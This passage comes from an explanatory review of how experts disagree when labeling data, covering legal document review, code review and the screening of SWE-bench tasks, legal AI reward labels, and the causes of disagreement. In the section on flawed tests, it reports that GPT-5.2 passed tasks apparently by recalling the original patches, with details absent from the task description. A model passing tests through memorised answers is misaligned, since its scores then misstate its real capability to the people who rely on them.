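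Programs C and D, from two companies that sell document-review software, classified the whole collection and matched the original lawyers better than either team did on every measure in the table. Roitblat and colleagues conclude that software is a reasonable substitute for a second human review. One likely reason for the closer match is that a program applies the same rule to every document, while a tired reviewer may not.

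The result is weaker evidence that the software was accurate, because the original lawyers' decisions were an unreliable reference. Each team marked as relevant only about half of the documents that those lawyers had considered relevant.

Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, settled the 1,487 disagreements between the two teams. He judged about 25% of the disputed documents relevant. His rulings raised agreement with the original lawyers to 79.8%, but overlap barely changed, at 18%. Most of the gain in agreement came from removing documents from the relevant list.

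### Seven groups and no winner

A company choosing a document-review provider had five candidates review the same documents and compared their decisions with those of its outside law firm. No candidate was clearly best, so the company got decisions from a second law firm. There was still no clear winner, and the company concluded that neither firm's labels were accurate enough to serve as the reference.

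In 2011, Barnett and Godjevac analyzed the seven sets of labels in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* Both worked for Autonomy, a software company, and they recommend giving software more of the work. The labels cover 12,130 emails, each grouped with its attachments. All seven groups of lawyers agreed on 43% of the emails. At least one group marked 7,960 as relevant, but all seven marked only 1,063 (13%) of those. Two groups picked at random would agree on about 75% of the emails, and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.47.

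The groups had about three hours of training on the same case, but the strictest marked 23% of the emails as relevant and the most generous marked 54%. These two groups also agreed least of any pair, at 65.5%, according to a table in Grossman and Cormack (2012), *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*.

With such different totals, the two groups could have agreed on at most 69%. The percentages imply that the strict group marked only about 2% of emails that the generous group rejected. So the generous group accepted nearly everything the strict group considered relevant, but used a looser standard.

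The two Verizon teams, by contrast, disagreed mostly about which documents were relevant rather than how many. They marked similar shares as relevant, 24% and 29%, so they could have agreed on as many as 95% of the documents.

An automated grader that gives each document a relevance score could match both the strict group and the generous group fairly well by moving its cutoff. Moving the cutoff would not let it match both Verizon teams, because they would have ranked the documents differently.

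### Difference of opinion or mistake

Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist, wanted to know whether reviewers disagree because relevance is a matter of opinion or because people make mistakes. They started with a game in which eleven players, most of them well-known lawyers or judges, picked out which of 25 T shapes were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler.

Every T had a correct answer, since its height and width differed by more than 5%. Yet agreement between pairs of players ranged from 12% to 100%, and individual players were right about 48% to 96% of the shapes. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that there is no correct answer. Two players agreed on everything because neither thought any T was taller than it was wide, and both were wrong about nine of them, so even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the answers are correct.

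Their main evidence comes from a 2009 TREC test based on seven invented legal requests, including one for documents about shredding evidence and another for emails about fantasy football. Law students and contract lawyers first labeled 49,285 documents. Teams testing search methods could then appeal any label to the senior lawyer assigned to that request. They appealed about 6% of the labels and won 89% of those appeals.

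Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 documents of each kind from the successful appeals, 623 in all by their sampling rule. For each one, either Grossman or Cormack decided whether it was clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable under the request and the senior lawyer's written guidelines:

| Senior lawyer's ruling | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, overturning "irrelevant" | 88% | 8% | 4% |
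| Irrelevant, overturning "relevant" | 89% | 3% | 8% |

In the shredding request, for example, an email that used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech was clearly irrelevant. An email about deleting extra copies of a credit list was arguable, because it was unclear whether deleting duplicates counted as destroying documents. Grossman and Cormack had expected most of the disputes to be arguable and were surprised that so few were.

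The selection of documents probably made mistakes look more common than they are among ordinary disagreements. A team has the most to gain from appealing a label that is plainly wrong, and the sample included only appeals that succeeded. Grossman and Cormack argue that each stage of selection favored controversial documents. This is true in that someone had disputed every document, but people also dispute obvious mistakes.

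Whether a document counts as "arguable" also depends on who judges it. For the shredding request, Grossman had been the senior lawyer and Cormack did the later check. He questioned ten of her rulings, calling nine documents arguable and one clearly relevant. When she judged the ten again without seeing any earlier labels, she repeated her original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. She and Cormack put only one of the ten in the same category. These were the hardest cases from that request, so they can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, but they show that even the person who set the standard did not apply it consistently to close cases.

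Both researchers helped to run TREC's legal program, and Cormack had also competed in it, so neither was independent of the test. They acknowledge this and published the documents so that others could check their decisions.

### The same reader, two years later

Later work by the same two researchers gives more weight to hard cases. For *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), Cormack and Grossman worked with Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist. He had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. At least two years later, he reclassified a sample of 2,798 without seeing his earlier decisions.

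From that sample, the researchers estimated how much his two readings would overlap across the collection. The overlap was 80.6% for emails that the state had to preserve because they concerned the Virginia Tech shooting, and 60.2% for emails that belonged in the public archive. The corresponding agreement rates were roughly 99% and 79%.

Christman then read the 901 emails on which he had disagreed with himself and called it "a challenging review". Cormack and Grossman take this as a sign that many of his disagreements arose because the emails were hard to classify, not just because he slipped. An archivist's decisions may differ from a lawyer's, but differences of opinion between people cannot explain the changes, because Christman made all the decisions himself, as an experienced archivist doing his usual work.

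### What reviewers' mistakes do to a program's score

When most documents are irrelevant, even rare mistakes by a reviewer can make a test of review software badly misleading. Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. A reviewer recognizes 70% of the relevant ones and marks 1% of the rest as relevant by mistake, which makes 700 + 990 = 1,690 marked documents. A perfect program would find all 1,000 relevant documents, but only 700 of the 1,690 that the reviewer marked. Measured against the reviewer's marks, its recall (the share of relevant documents it finds) would appear to be 41%.

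In the 2009 TREC test, the estimated recall of the best entries on four requests rose from under 20% to about 80% after the senior lawyers ruled on the appeals, even though the programs' output had not changed. Cormack and Grossman explain the jump with this kind of arithmetic, while other researchers have blamed bias among the first reviewers. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) found that disputed labels can still be good enough to rank search systems, even if each system's score is far off.

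Cormack and Grossman also dispute an older claim that human agreement puts a "practical upper bound" of about 65% on both recall and precision, which is the share of marked documents that are relevant. They simulated reviews of a TREC news and document collection for which three people had each labeled documents. One person's labels served as the reference, and the other two stood in for reviewers:

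| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Program's selection, unchecked | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| One person checks the program's selection | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| Second person settles disputes between person and program | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The last method scored higher on both measures than a person who read everything, although it relied on the same fallible people. Looking for disagreements between a person and a program is an easy way to find documents that deserve a second look. The table also shows that a single human check threw out many relevant documents along with the irrelevant ones.

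Lawyers and consultants still disagree about whether that check is worth doing. A 2020 article reported that human review significantly improved the set of documents a program had selected. Grossman and Cormack (2021) argued that the article contained a material error, and that human screening raises precision but lowers recall. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021), who advise law firms on review software and helped write the article, then defended it.

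### Labels for legal AI

Lawyers' disagreements can also cost clients money outside lawsuits. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, which is about reviewing a company's contracts before a deal, gives the example of a client who faces a fine because one lawyer thought a document was irrelevant. Developers of legal AI need labels for whether an answer gets the law right, which is a harder question than relevance.

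Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used language models to produce such labels. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered each question from six different sets of source passages. Three of the sets lacked the passage with the answer, so the right response was to decline. One language model labeled all 2,400 responses, and three others labeled them again as a check:

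| What the models judged | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response answered or declined | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Whether the sources supported it | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Whether it was correct | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Whether it was complete | 91.5% | 0.722 |

The models decided whether a response was correct by comparing it with a reference answer that an expert had already written. Two lawyers working without that answer could disagree about the law itself. The difference between the 0.771 and the Verizon teams' 0.24 therefore doesn't show that models judge legal questions more reliably than lawyers.

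Because the four models agree, the labels depend little on which one assigned them. But the models may also share errors, and a lawyer might have given different labels. Franzone and colleagues say that agreement among models cannot replace validation by legal experts.

Lawyers might differ, for example, on how complete an answer must be. One question in the dataset is whether jurors must be excused if they have seen publicity about the case before trial. The answer "No" is correct, but the preferred response adds that judges can usually deal with the problem by instructing the jury. Lawyers could agree that both statements are true and still disagree about whether the second is essential.

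The check is also less reassuring for legal judgments than for simpler ones. The researchers turned the labels into 1,220 pairs of better and worse responses, and 91.7% of the pairs kept the same order with the other models' labels. But 957 of the pairs depended only on whether each response answered or declined, and 99.8% of those kept their order. Of the other 263 pairs, which depended on support, correctness or completeness, about 164 (62%) kept their order.

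Finding out how these labels compare with lawyers' would require at least two lawyers to label the same responses independently. Researchers could then check whether a model agrees with a lawyer as often as another lawyer does.

### Whether there is a correct answer

Grossman and Cormack believe nearly every document has a correct label, which careful reviewers can find by applying the request and the written guidelines. On this view, developers can build a trustworthy reference by having an informed senior lawyer settle disputes, even though that lawyer will sometimes be wrong.

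The senior lawyers in the 2008 TREC test disagreed, in comments that Roitblat and colleagues quote. They wrote that how broadly a lawyer defines relevance depends on who is asking, how risky it is to hand the documents over, and whether the client is willing to be challenged for withholding too much. The same lawyer may draw the line differently at different times in the same case. They concluded that a fixed reference is extremely hard to establish and that software cannot completely take over the review.

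Roitblat and colleagues accept that lawyers make such choices but don't see them as an obstacle to automation. A lawyer who wants a broad definition is not deciding at random, so a program can learn to apply that definition. Barnett and Godjevac would go further and treat relevance as a matter of degree, with software handling the clear cases and people reviewing the ambiguous ones.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Grossman and Cormack tested documents against guidelines that a senior lawyer had already written, while the TREC lawyers were describing the choices that go into writing such guidelines. Once someone has written the guidelines, many disputes have a correct answer, but two competent lawyers could write different guidelines for the same request without either being mistaken.

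A direct test would have several senior lawyers independently write guidelines for the same request and then label the same documents. If their labels mostly matched, one lawyer's rulings would be a fair reference for any program. Otherwise, a program could score almost perfectly when graded against one lawyer's labels and fail against those of an equally competent lawyer.

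## Programmers reviewing the same code

When a programmer proposes a change, called a patch, to a shared software project, other programmers usually review it first. They decide whether the patch works and whether to accept it. Automated tests can partly settle whether it works by running the code and checking the results, but they can't settle whether to accept it, because a working patch may still be hard to maintain or do less than the reviewers want.

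### Opposing votes

In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2020), Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues studied 49,694 patches that each had more than one reviewer. They came from four projects in two open-source communities, OpenStack (cloud computing) and Qt (user interfaces). Automated checks screened out style violations and obvious errors before reviewers voted +1 or −1. Members of a project's core team could also vote +2 to approve a patch or −2 to block it.

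On 27% of the patches, at least one reviewer voted for and another against the same version:

| Project | Opposing votes | Average reviewers when votes didn't conflict | Merged when approval came first, then a block | Merged when a block came first, then approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (OpenStack) | 32% | 3.65 | 46% | 94% |
| Neutron (OpenStack) | 37% | 4.07 | 58% | 92% |
| QtBase (Qt) | 19% | 2.30 | 56% | 82% |
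| Qt Creator (Qt) | 15% | 2.17 | 43% | 75% |

("Merged" means that the patch eventually became part of the project's code.)

The number of reviewers alone could explain most of the difference between OpenStack and Qt, so OpenStack's reviewers didn't necessarily disagree more than Qt's. If every reviewer independently voted against 11% of patches, two reviewers would cast opposing votes on 20% of patches, and four would do so on 37%.

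The votes also weren't independent, so they can't be converted into a kappa. Reviewers often stay out of a discussion once someone else has raised a concern, which hides whether they agree with it. Positive votes came before negative ones in 70% of the patches with opposing votes.

Under 1% of patches had a direct conflict between an approval and a block. In one QtBase review, a core member approved a patch and another blocked it because it didn't cover enough. They discussed it for five days without agreeing, and a month later the patch's author abandoned it and never submitted another. The reviewers disagreed about how much the patch should do, which a test of the existing code could not have settled.

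Patches with equally strong votes for and against were merged 71% of the time on average. As the table shows, a patch was much more likely to be merged if the approval came after the block, though only 91 patches had votes in that order. The order may not have caused the difference, because a few senior reviewers with managerial roles seemed to join late to support high-priority work, and those patches might have been merged anyway.

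A merge doesn't prove that the reviewers who voted for the patch were right, either. Authors often revised a patch after an objection, so the merged version may not be the one the reviewers disagreed about. Patches that received both an approval and a block were also more often abandoned for reasons outside the code, such as release schedules or someone else's solution to the same problem. An automated grader given only the code could not predict those decisions.

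### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, grades them entirely with tests. Each of its 500 tasks gives an agent a project's code and a description of a real problem. Hidden tests check whether the agent's patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers whether they would accept such patches. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI models, although they may have recognized some.

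The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as a measure of how inconsistent maintainers are, and divides the AI models' acceptance rates by it. The averages below are worked out from METR's published gaps, and they count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
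| After the adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24 points |

Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or nearly 60% after the adjustment.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they sometimes do, the real gap is larger.

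Inconsistency may not be the only reason maintainers rejected human patches. They had no access to the automated checks they normally use, and a project's standards may have changed since the original decision. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the objections were probably minor. The gap stayed about the same when METR counted every patch rated at least 80% of the way there as a pass.

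Personal standards could also explain some of the differences between projects. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, the data can't separate the maintainer's strictness from the project's. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study can't show how often two maintainers agree.

Taste accounts for only part of the gap. Some maintainers rejected patches for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, even though those patches had passed the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites similar evidence from a project that wrote stricter tests for the benchmark. About 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

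### Screening the tasks

The benchmark's tests can also fail patches that work. Each problem's tests come from the human patch that originally fixed it, and the patch's author usually wrote them to check that particular fix. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the tasks with unfair tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 professional developers who had passed a qualifying test examined 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench.

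Three developers independently labeled each task. They rated from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe) how unclear the problem description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the highest of the three ratings on each question and removed the task if either was 2 or 3. A single developer's rating could therefore get a task removed even if the other two thought it was fine.

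This rule flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Those flags and other problems led OpenAI to remove 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that this was probably too strict, but preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that remained.

OpenAI didn't report how often the developers agreed, but it released their labels. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (*SPICE*, 2025) used those labels to calculate a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the descriptions (the paper gives 0.21 elsewhere). They counted ratings of 0 and 1 as acceptable and 2 and 3 as unacceptable.

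When three people split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Combined with the alpha of 0.41 and the 61.1% of tasks flagged for their tests, this implies that two developers agreed on the tests roughly 71% to 73% of the time, and that the three developers split on roughly 40% to 44% of tasks. So for about two thirds of the tasks flagged for unfair tests, at least one developer had found the tests acceptable.

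The same calculation gives 75% to 79% agreement on the descriptions. This is higher than for the tests even though alpha is lower, because the developers rated most descriptions acceptable.

Oliva and colleagues had no more success when they applied OpenAI's instructions to 840 tasks from another dataset. Seven researchers with professional programming experience spent a week studying OpenAI's labels, then met regularly to discuss disagreements. Their weekly alphas ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for descriptions and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests. Agreement on tests was highest in a week when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they worked on an unfamiliar database tool. Knowing a project well may improve agreement more than practice with the rating scale does.

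Developers also disagree on more factual questions about these tasks. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two annotators marked which kinds of information each of the benchmark's 500 problem descriptions contained. Their median kappa was 0.57.

Some researchers avoid these disagreements by using only tasks with unanimous labels. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) does this to test automated labelers, though errors still had to be removed by hand. Its Python dataset has 833 tasks with labels for the tests. An automated labeler that does well on these tasks may do much worse on tasks where the developers disagreed.

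### What the screening missed

Before OpenAI re-examined the benchmark, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed. Epoch AI expressed confidence because maintainers had merged every original patch and three people had checked every task. But the maintainers had judged whether each patch was good enough for the project, not whether its tests would be fair to someone who wrote a different patch.

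OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a far higher rate among the hardest tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
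|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A programmer who solves the problem but chooses another name will fail. Another task comes from a patch that fixed three separate problems. Its description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three.

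The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audited tasks tended to stay unsolved, and unfair tests are one reason for that. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Many flawed tasks passed a screening in which any of three developers could reject them. This rule works well only if the developers miss different flaws. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 tasks are flawed, and that each developer misses 30% of the flawed tasks and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, about 16 flawed tasks and 292 sound ones pass, so about 5% of the final set is flawed.

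Now suppose that 500 of the flaws are easy to spot and 100 are subtle. Each developer misses 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the subtle ones, which is still 30% overall. About 55 flawed tasks now survive, making up 16% of the final set. With these invented numbers, shared errors triple the share of bad tasks even though each developer is as accurate as before.

Unfair tests are a likely source of shared errors because, to recognize one, a developer has to imagine a correct solution that would fail it. This is hard for someone who has just read the original solution and doesn't know the project well. The developers in 2024 had time to study each project but weren't necessarily experts in it. By 2026, OpenAI also had many failed AI attempts to help find suspicious tasks.

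The results also depend on how strictly a fair test is defined. The 2024 instructions allowed a rating of 1 for tests that accept most solutions but might reject unusual ones, so a task could enter the benchmark with a known minor flaw. Aggarwal and Hu used a stricter standard. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models could describe a reasonable solution that the tests would reject. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On separate tasks whose tests were already known to be fair or unfair, the method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

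To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the originals. Of these, 61% passed, though some probably did so only because the new tests were too weak. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

METR's maintainers, by contrast, accepted a test-failing patch for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible, because maintainers also rejected most of the patches that had passed. A maintainer may reject a patch that works, so a rejection doesn't show that the patch should have failed the tests.

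Flawed tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer, since a test that fails most correct solutions may still pass a model that has memorized the original one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added in a later version of the software.

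### The replacement had the same problem

In the February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks were called broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were called broken.

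The two reviews counted 200 and 249 broken tasks, or 27% and 34% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between them. These percentages make the reviews look more consistent than they were. The reviews could have agreed on at most 237 of the 286 tasks they covered, or 83%, for a kappa of no more than 0.51. They weren't fully independent either, because the engineers could see the automated analysis after forming their own view. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed broken ones.

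*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a later revision from Scale AI and Reflection AI, changed many more tasks, repairing or removing 480 of the 731. Some may have needed only a small correction, so the 480 were not necessarily all unusable.

The revision also used a more direct check than asking people whether a task looked fair. After one engineer revised a task's instructions, another had to solve the task from the text alone. If the second engineer's solution passes the tests, the instructions contain enough information for at least one person to succeed, but a different engineer could still write a correct solution that fails.

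## How the fields compare and why experts disagree

The table below gives one main figure for each field except radiology, which has two because agreement in routine screening differs so much from agreement on a difficult test set.

| Field | Who is compared, and on what | Labels to choose from | Agreement | Kappa | Can a later fact settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Two OpenAI researchers, on the better summary | 2 | 73% | 0.46 | No |
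| AI answers | Two physicians, on whether an answer meets a criterion | 2 | 77.5% | 0.36 | No |
| Radiology, test set | Two radiologists, on whether to recommend a biopsy | 2 | 85% | 0.49 | Partly, by biopsy or follow-up |
| Radiology, screening | Two readers, on whether to recall a woman | 2 | 94–97% | 0.62 | Partly, by biopsy or follow-up |
| Pathology | Two pathologists, on the class of a skin biopsy | 5 | 55% | 0.42 | Rarely for one patient |
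| Law | Two review teams, on whether a document is relevant | 2 | 70% | 0.24 | No |
| Code | Two developers, on whether a task's tests are fair | 2 | 71–73% | 0.41 | Partly, if a correct solution fails |

The pathologists come last on percent agreement but fourth on kappa because they had five labels to choose from and everyone else had two. The physicians fall from third on percent agreement to sixth on kappa because they marked most criteria "met" and would often have matched by chance. The code figures are less direct than the others because the 0.41 is a Krippendorff's alpha and the percentages are estimates based on it.

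Kappa doesn't make the rows comparable either, because the researchers chose their items in different ways. The radiology test set and the skin biopsies contained far more abnormal cases than doctors normally see, while the screening readers mostly saw healthy women. The table therefore can't show that lawyers are less reliable than radiologists.

Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they show that experts agree more on clear cases. OpenAI's researchers agreed more often when the two summaries they were comparing differed clearly, and pathologists matched the panel far more often on invasive breast cancer than on atypia.

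Experts also agree more on narrower questions. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of US research, describes nurses and physicians who reviewed the same medical records. They had fair to moderate agreement on whether patients had complications, but agreed barely more than chance on the quality of care. Merging categories has a similar effect. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists correctly diagnosed two related breast conditions 17% and 58% of the time. When the two counted as one, they were correct 74% of the time. At least part of that gain is automatic, because confusing one condition with the other no longer counts as a mistake.

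Agreement also rises after discussion, but that is weaker evidence of reliability, for reasons that depend on why people disagreed in the first place.

### Three causes

Two labelers may disagree because one of them slipped, because the item is truly borderline, or because they apply different standards. Each cause leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | The same labeler sees the item again | Many labelers see the item | Who disagrees |
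|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects the label | Nearly all agree | Anyone, occasionally |
| Borderline item | Often changes the label | They split | No stable sides |
| Different standards | Repeats the label | They split | The same people take the same sides |

No single measurement separates slips, borderline items and differing standards. A changed label can come from a slip or a borderline item, and a split vote can come from a borderline item or from two groups with different standards.

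Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build these causes into a statistical model. In its fullest form, a label depends on five things:

- μ, the answer that labelers share
- δ, this labeler's own reading of the item
- β, how hard the item is for anyone
- ρ, the labeler's general habits, such as strictness
- σ, passing influences such as tiredness

Slips belong to σ and borderline items to β, while different standards can appear in either δ or ρ.

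### Slips and inconsistency

Repeat labeling is the most direct test of inconsistency. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past ChatGPT requests. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
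|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Differences between people can't explain the changes, because the test compares each person only with themselves. The people also didn't lack expertise, since the requests were their own.

The chance level is below 50%, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time. If they did so as often as in the full dataset (18% of judgments), random choices would repeat the original preference 41% of the time. Slight preferences therefore probably carried some information. The 15-point gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, because there were so few comparisons.

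The pathologists who read skin biopsies twice put 33% of slides in a different class the second time, and two different pathologists disagreed on 45%. By the same rough reasoning as for the radiologists, individual inconsistency could account for nearly three quarters of the disagreement between pathologists.

People can sometimes identify their own mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The labelers could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

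The labelers still supported 89% of their own explanations. But 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one label that had lost the support of everyone who chose it.

In one item, the first sentence gave a newspaper's price for preprints as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents" each, and the second put the cost at up to $5. One labeler decided that the first sentence implied the second and explained why. On rereading, all four labelers rejected that explanation, including the one who wrote it, which suggests the label was a slip. Another labeler called the sentences contradictory and later took it back, but two others found the explanation for that label reasonable.

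Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed the explanations that their own writers no longer supported. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three labelers accepted. Part of that larger rise is automatic, because removing labels that other people reject removes disagreement. Persuasion may explain some of even the smaller rise, since the labelers saw one another's explanations before judging their own.

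The researchers drew their items from a collection on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so 37.6% isn't a typical error rate. Even after people had withdrawn their own mistakes, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each.

### Borderline items

Two or three labels are too few to show that an item is borderline. Suppose that 19 out of 20 labelers would give a clear item the same label, and that labelers would divide evenly on a borderline item. Three labelers will split two to one on 14% of the clear items and 75% of the borderline ones. If clear items are ten times as common, about two thirds of the split votes will come from clear items where a labeler made a mistake.

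Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which the original labelers had disagreed. With that many labels, a split of 95 to 5 is easy to tell from one of 50 to 50. Most of the items remained divided, so a few careless labelers can't have caused all the disagreement.

Chew and colleagues used the 500 sentence pairs to estimate how much each source of variation mattered, counting a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between labelers and 0.22 between the two rounds of labeling. Errors therefore varied more between items than between labelers, though four labelers are too few to estimate reliably how much people differ.

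Labelers' odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, but this is partly circular because the researchers used the labels to identify which items were ambiguous. A more informative result is that labelers' odds of later rejecting their own label were about a third lower for these items. Accidental mistakes can't easily explain why labelers departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items but were more likely to stand by their choice.

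Asking the labelers which items are difficult takes less work. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, the three experts' form included a question about whether each biopsy was borderline between two diagnoses. Such a question can identify a difficult item after a single reading, but only if the expert notices the difficulty.

### Different standards

If labelers agree with themselves much more than with each other, they probably apply different standards. For *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) had people label over 1.6 million tweets as negative, neutral or positive, with some tweets appearing twice. Two people labeled over 90% of the German tweets. When their labels were compared with their own earlier ones, the alphas were 0.59 and 0.76, but alpha between labelers was only 0.34.

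If the two had shared a standard and differed only through random inconsistency, their alpha with each other would have been roughly

√(0.59 × 0.76) = 0.67

The actual value was about half that. Much of the gap came from consistent differences in how the two people read the tweets, so more careful work by either of them would not have closed it.

Such differences are hard to predict from the labelers' characteristics. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that variation may depend largely on how individual labelers respond to certain items, and less on the labelers' characteristics or the items alone. Choosing labelers from a balanced mix of backgrounds may therefore not produce a balanced mix of standards.

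In preference comparisons, different standards often mean different tastes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several labelers per pair of chatbot answers. Labelers preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then analyzed samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories:

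| What people seem to have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| What an unclear request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| How technical an answer should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
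| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model was able to do | 4% | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. One person may prefer a 53-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and another the 356-word version, without either making a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not labelers' errors. Their taxonomy is weak support for this, because it has no category for labelers' mistakes. Its "errors" are mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which labelers may overlook or weigh differently. A difference in length between two answers also doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. If each of four labelers mislabels 5% of clear pairs, about 19% of those pairs will show a disagreement, and many of them will happen to contain answers of different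 lengths.

The researchers didn't always agree on the causes either. When three of them labeled the same samples, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

Filtering out disputed pairs can also hide much of the disagreement between labelers. HelpSteer2 had a weighted kappa of 0.389 with its most disputed pairs included, while its filtered successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, had one of about 0.89. The datasets differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

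### Noise or information

Developers have usually treated disagreement as noise, taking the majority label or dropping items on which people disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this throws away information, because several labels may be reasonable. She prefers the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. In her examples, it makes sense to expect a single answer when people label whether an image contains a bird, but often not when they label whether a comment is toxic.

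Plank distinguishes variation from mistakes caused by lapses of attention, and calls separating the two an important challenge. She later worked on the study of 500 sentence pairs, which found many examples of both.

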